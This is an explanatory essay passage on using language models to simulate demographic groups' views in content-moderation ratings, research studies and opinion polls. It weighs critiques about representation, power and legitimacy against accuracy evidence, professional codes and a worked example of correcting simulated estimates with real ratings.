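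Someone who chooses an agent, checks its positions and can switch it off has authorized it in Pitkin's formal sense. A demographic profile such as "Black woman, aged 35, college degree" doesn't belong to a particular person who could do these things. Authorizing one's own agent doesn't authorize it to speak for anyone else. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) discusses the further step of combining individual views into a representation of a group, such as a political party, without erasing disagreement among its members.

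Accuracy may not be the right test for such agents. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that comparing an AI representative with people's stated preferences treats it as a *delegate*, which should decide as they would. A *trustee* should serve people's interests, even against their immediate preferences. A trustee therefore needs more supervision, because a disagreement with the people it represents does not show that it has made a mistake.

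### The case against replacing participants

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with AI, including three commercial products. Fourteen proposals cited speed, eight lower costs, eight more diverse data and six protecting people from harm. One of the reviewed papers estimated that a language model was about 30 times cheaper than workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

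Agnew and colleagues separate practical objections to replacing human participants with models from intrinsic ones. The practical objections are that models invent information, miss changes in attitudes after their training, represent minority opinions poorly, and can't supply measurements such as reaction times. Better technology might solve these problems. The intrinsic objections are that replacing participants conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding, however accurate the model is.

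They use "inclusion" to mean sharing power. Participants can withhold their data, opt out, express discontent or resist a project, and replacing them with simulations transfers those powers to the developer. This is especially troubling when the developer simulates people whom researchers have historically excluded or exploited. Simulation can make a dataset look more diverse without giving the people it describes any more influence.

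This argument is strong against replacing the members of an advisory board. It is weaker for ordinary annotation, where someone who rates 20 comments has little power to begin with. Agnew and colleagues also criticize participation that gives people no real influence. But even an annotator with a short contract can quit or report abuse.

According to the argument about understanding, researchers interpret a participant's answers by assuming that they would see the situation the same way in the participant's place. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that enters a laboratory, nudges a mouse and registers a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher has no grounds for counting the 2 as a preference. Language models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human text, but they sometimes give humanlike answers for other reasons, such as a tendency to pick the first option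 in a list.

This objection seems weaker against the perfect simulator. If its output always matches a person's answer, a researcher can interpret the output in the same way as the answer. Existing models don't match people's answers well enough to make that safe.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of simulation can point out that small samples of people also give poor estimates, and that a model's estimate is sometimes closer to a group's real average than a few members' ratings are. This doesn't answer the argument about power, but it is relevant to the many developers who want only an estimate.

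Developers may also want to simulate ratings because some people are hard to reach and rating can harm those who do it, but the evidence for simulation in these cases is mixed. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), suggests that models are probably least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach. There is often little text from these groups for a model to learn from. Simulation is then weakest where developers most want it, and they have few real ratings to check it against.

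Protecting people from harm is a better reason to use a model in their place. Agnew and colleagues accept that their practical objections don't defeat it, although they think the intrinsic ones still apply. For example, a developer could use a model to screen out the most disturbing material and ask people about the rest. But some people may want to judge hateful material about their own group despite the distress, and deciding for them that they need protection would exclude them again.

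Probably the best argument for simulating a group's perspective is that developers would often otherwise rely on an unexamined majority vote. A filter that ignores Black annotators' objections doesn't include Black people, even if humans rated its training data. Even an imperfect simulation could flag comments for another look. This argument works only if the developer would not otherwise have hired people from the group. If a company planned to hire 50 Black annotators and buys a simulator instead, the simulator should be compared with those 50 people rather than with the majority vote.

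### Knowledge from experience

Some critics of simulation argue that belonging to a group gives people knowledge that outsiders lack. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory, which holds that a disadvantaged position can reveal things about society that are hard to see from a privileged one. In content moderation, someone who often receives a coded insult may recognize a new version of it before anyone has explained it in writing, and therefore before a model that learns from text could learn what it means.

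Critics reply that members of a group have different experiences and often disagree, so membership alone can't guarantee insight. If two women disagree about whether a joke is sexist, their gender doesn't settle who is right. Treating any member as an authority also risks the same essentialism that makes simulated voices misleading. Many standpoint theorists accept part of this and say that people have to achieve a standpoint, usually by reflecting together on their experience, rather than acquiring it automatically.

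Experience does not always help people predict what others will say. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, a GPT model estimated women's toxicity judgements more accurately than individual women did. But an accurate estimate of how many women would object does not explain why they would, or reveal a problem that no one has asked about. If a group's standpoint comes from shared reflection, developers would learn more from a discussion among group members than from their separate ratings, real or simulated.

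### What people accept as legitimate

Whether people accept a decision is partly an empirical question. Micek and Solovey (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, tested juries of real people, who discussed political posts from Reddit before deciding whether to remove them. The 31 jurors sat in groups of two to five, with liberals and conservatives on separate juries. Each jury had six minutes per case and could act only if all its members agreed.

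Jurors on both sides thought the process was fair and were satisfied with the verdicts. Liberals typically rated the process a "somewhat" legitimate use of a platform's power, and conservatives "a little". With so few jurors, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Some conservatives objected in principle to regulating speech online, and a fairer choice of jurors wouldn't change that objection.

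Liberal juries removed only six posts and conservative juries only two, while Reddit's moderators had removed 76 and 72 from the same two collections. The requirement for unanimity favoured leaving posts up, and the researchers had already excluded the most toxic ones. The moderators were also enforcing their communities' rules, while the jurors judged whether a post was likely to cause harm.

In a second stage, 24 people spent two weeks reading posts that either the juries or Reddit's moderators had filtered. Their opinions of the posts didn't differ significantly between the two systems. Micek and Solovey take this as a sign that jury moderation would be acceptable, but nothing in the responses suggested that readers knew which system had filtered their posts. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people accept a decision more readily when they know that a jury made it. The researchers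 also didn't ask jurors how legitimate they considered ordinary moderation, so the results don't show that jurors preferred jury moderation.

Micek and Solovey also describe a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues that compared paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. People considered expert panels the most legitimate, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. This helps the case for simulation a little, since a more accurate model should produce more decisions that people agree with. But none of this work tested a simulated jury. A direct test would show everyone the same verdict but tell some people that it came from a real jury, others that it came from a simulated one, and the rest that it came from an ordinary classifier.

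The same experiment gives some support to the concern about harm. After the jurors had moderated, the researchers contacted five whose questionnaire scores suggested at least moderate secondary traumatic stress. Without scores from before the study, it isn't clear that moderating caused the stress.

### Polls without respondents

Polling and market research have adopted simulated respondents faster than content moderation has. In March 2026, Axios reported that 88% of Americans viewed maternal mortality as a serious problem. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains that the figure came from AI agents built by the company Aaru, with no human respondents. It also reports that the survey company Qualtrics now lets clients combine human and synthetic panels, and that the company Simile raised $100 million to predict human behaviour.

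YouGov (2026), a major polling company, promotes its *digital twins*, simulations of particular people. Karpas (2026) reports in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* that political campaigns can hold simulated focus groups. Social scientists also use simulated respondents to pilot studies and to stand in for people who are hard to recruit, according to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026).

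FiftyPlusOne, which averages polls and forecasts elections, refuses to include simulated responses. It argues that a poll is a way of asking people what they think, while a simulation predicts what they would say. It accepts that such predictions may become very accurate.

Interviewing 50,000 randomly chosen people instead of 500 cuts a poll's margin of error from about 4.4 percentage points to 0.4. Generating more answers from a simulator makes its estimates look more precise without correcting its errors. Averaging several simulators may not help much either, because they learn from similar text and polls.

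Tests in 2026 support this caution. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), found that they exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

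Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared predictions for 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and with only 14 races, a few unusual results could change the comparison. The gap is small enough that better simulators might close it, but FiftyPlusOne's argument about what a poll is for would remain.

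Professional bodies have responded mainly with definitions and disclosure rules. The ICC/Esomar code (2025), which over 60 research associations recognize, defines an individual as a human being, as distinct from a synthetic persona. Esomar has also issued guidance for companies that buy synthetic data, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) states that AI-generated responses aren't "participants" and that researchers shouldn't call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". The code doesn't ban simulation, but researchers must explain how they generated the responses, report how many humans answered, and make clear when a sample mixes human and AI-generated responses.

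Readers usually can't tell from a poll's percentages whether real people answered. In August 2026, an organization admitted inventing polls as a "social experiment". AAPOR (2026) said in a statement that at least one news outlet, some polling aggregators and a political candidate had shared the results. It didn't say that AI was involved, but a simulated poll that isn't clearly labelled could mislead people in the same way.

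These codes apply to opinion research, not to training a content filter, but a developer could still follow them by publishing how many ratings came from people and how it produced the rest. Under AAPOR's definitions, a company that prompted a model with profiles of Black people couldn't say it had surveyed Black users.

### When simulation supplements people and when it displaces them

Simulation is easiest to justify when people will check or correct the result. Rothschild and colleagues consider three uses, in order of increasing risk. Researchers can have a model complete a questionnaire before people do, to find confusing questions. They can use it to fill gaps in real data, which is riskier when a group has few or no real respondents. Replacing respondents altogether is riskiest because there may be no human answers to check the results against. In content moderation, the safest equivalent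 is probably to use simulated ratings to find comments on which groups might disagree, then ask members of those groups about them.

A modest number of real ratings can also correct a simulator's estimates. Suppose a model predicts that members of a group would call 30% of 10,000 comments toxic. The developer chooses 400 of the comments at random and asks a randomly chosen member to rate each one. The members call 37% of this sample toxic, while the model predicts 29%. Adding the 8-point difference to the model's overall figure gives a corrected estimate of 38%.

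If the model and the members disagreed on 15% of the 400 comments, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 for the 400 ratings alone. This is about as precise as an estimate from 650 ratings without the model. A much less accurate model would have made the corrected estimate noisier than the ratings alone, and the developer could have seen this from the same 400 ratings. But the method corrects only the overall percentage, and the model may still be wrong about particular comments.

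Correcting one bias isn't enough to make a simulation representative. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) notes that changing prompts to make simulated people give fewer socially desirable answers also shifts their political views. Developers therefore need to compare the simulation with real members of the group again for each new use and as opinions change.

For decisions that affect a group's rights or standing, members need control as well as an accurate estimate of their views. Agnew and colleagues suggest involving them in setting the agenda and letting them monitor the models that substitute for them, express discontent and seek remedies. Some communities may prefer to leave routine ratings to a model, and Agnew and colleagues recommend asking them. A group that made this choice and could reverse it would have authorized the simulation, at least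 for that task. Someone would still have to decide who can agree on the group's behalf, since members may disagree about that too.

Simulating a group displaces its members when an owner uses the simulation to avoid hiring them, cites it as proof that they approve, or treats its answers as final. This can happen even if every predicted rating is correct. For example, if a platform simulates a group's ratings and closes its appeals process, it has a better estimate of what members think, but they have less power to change what it does.
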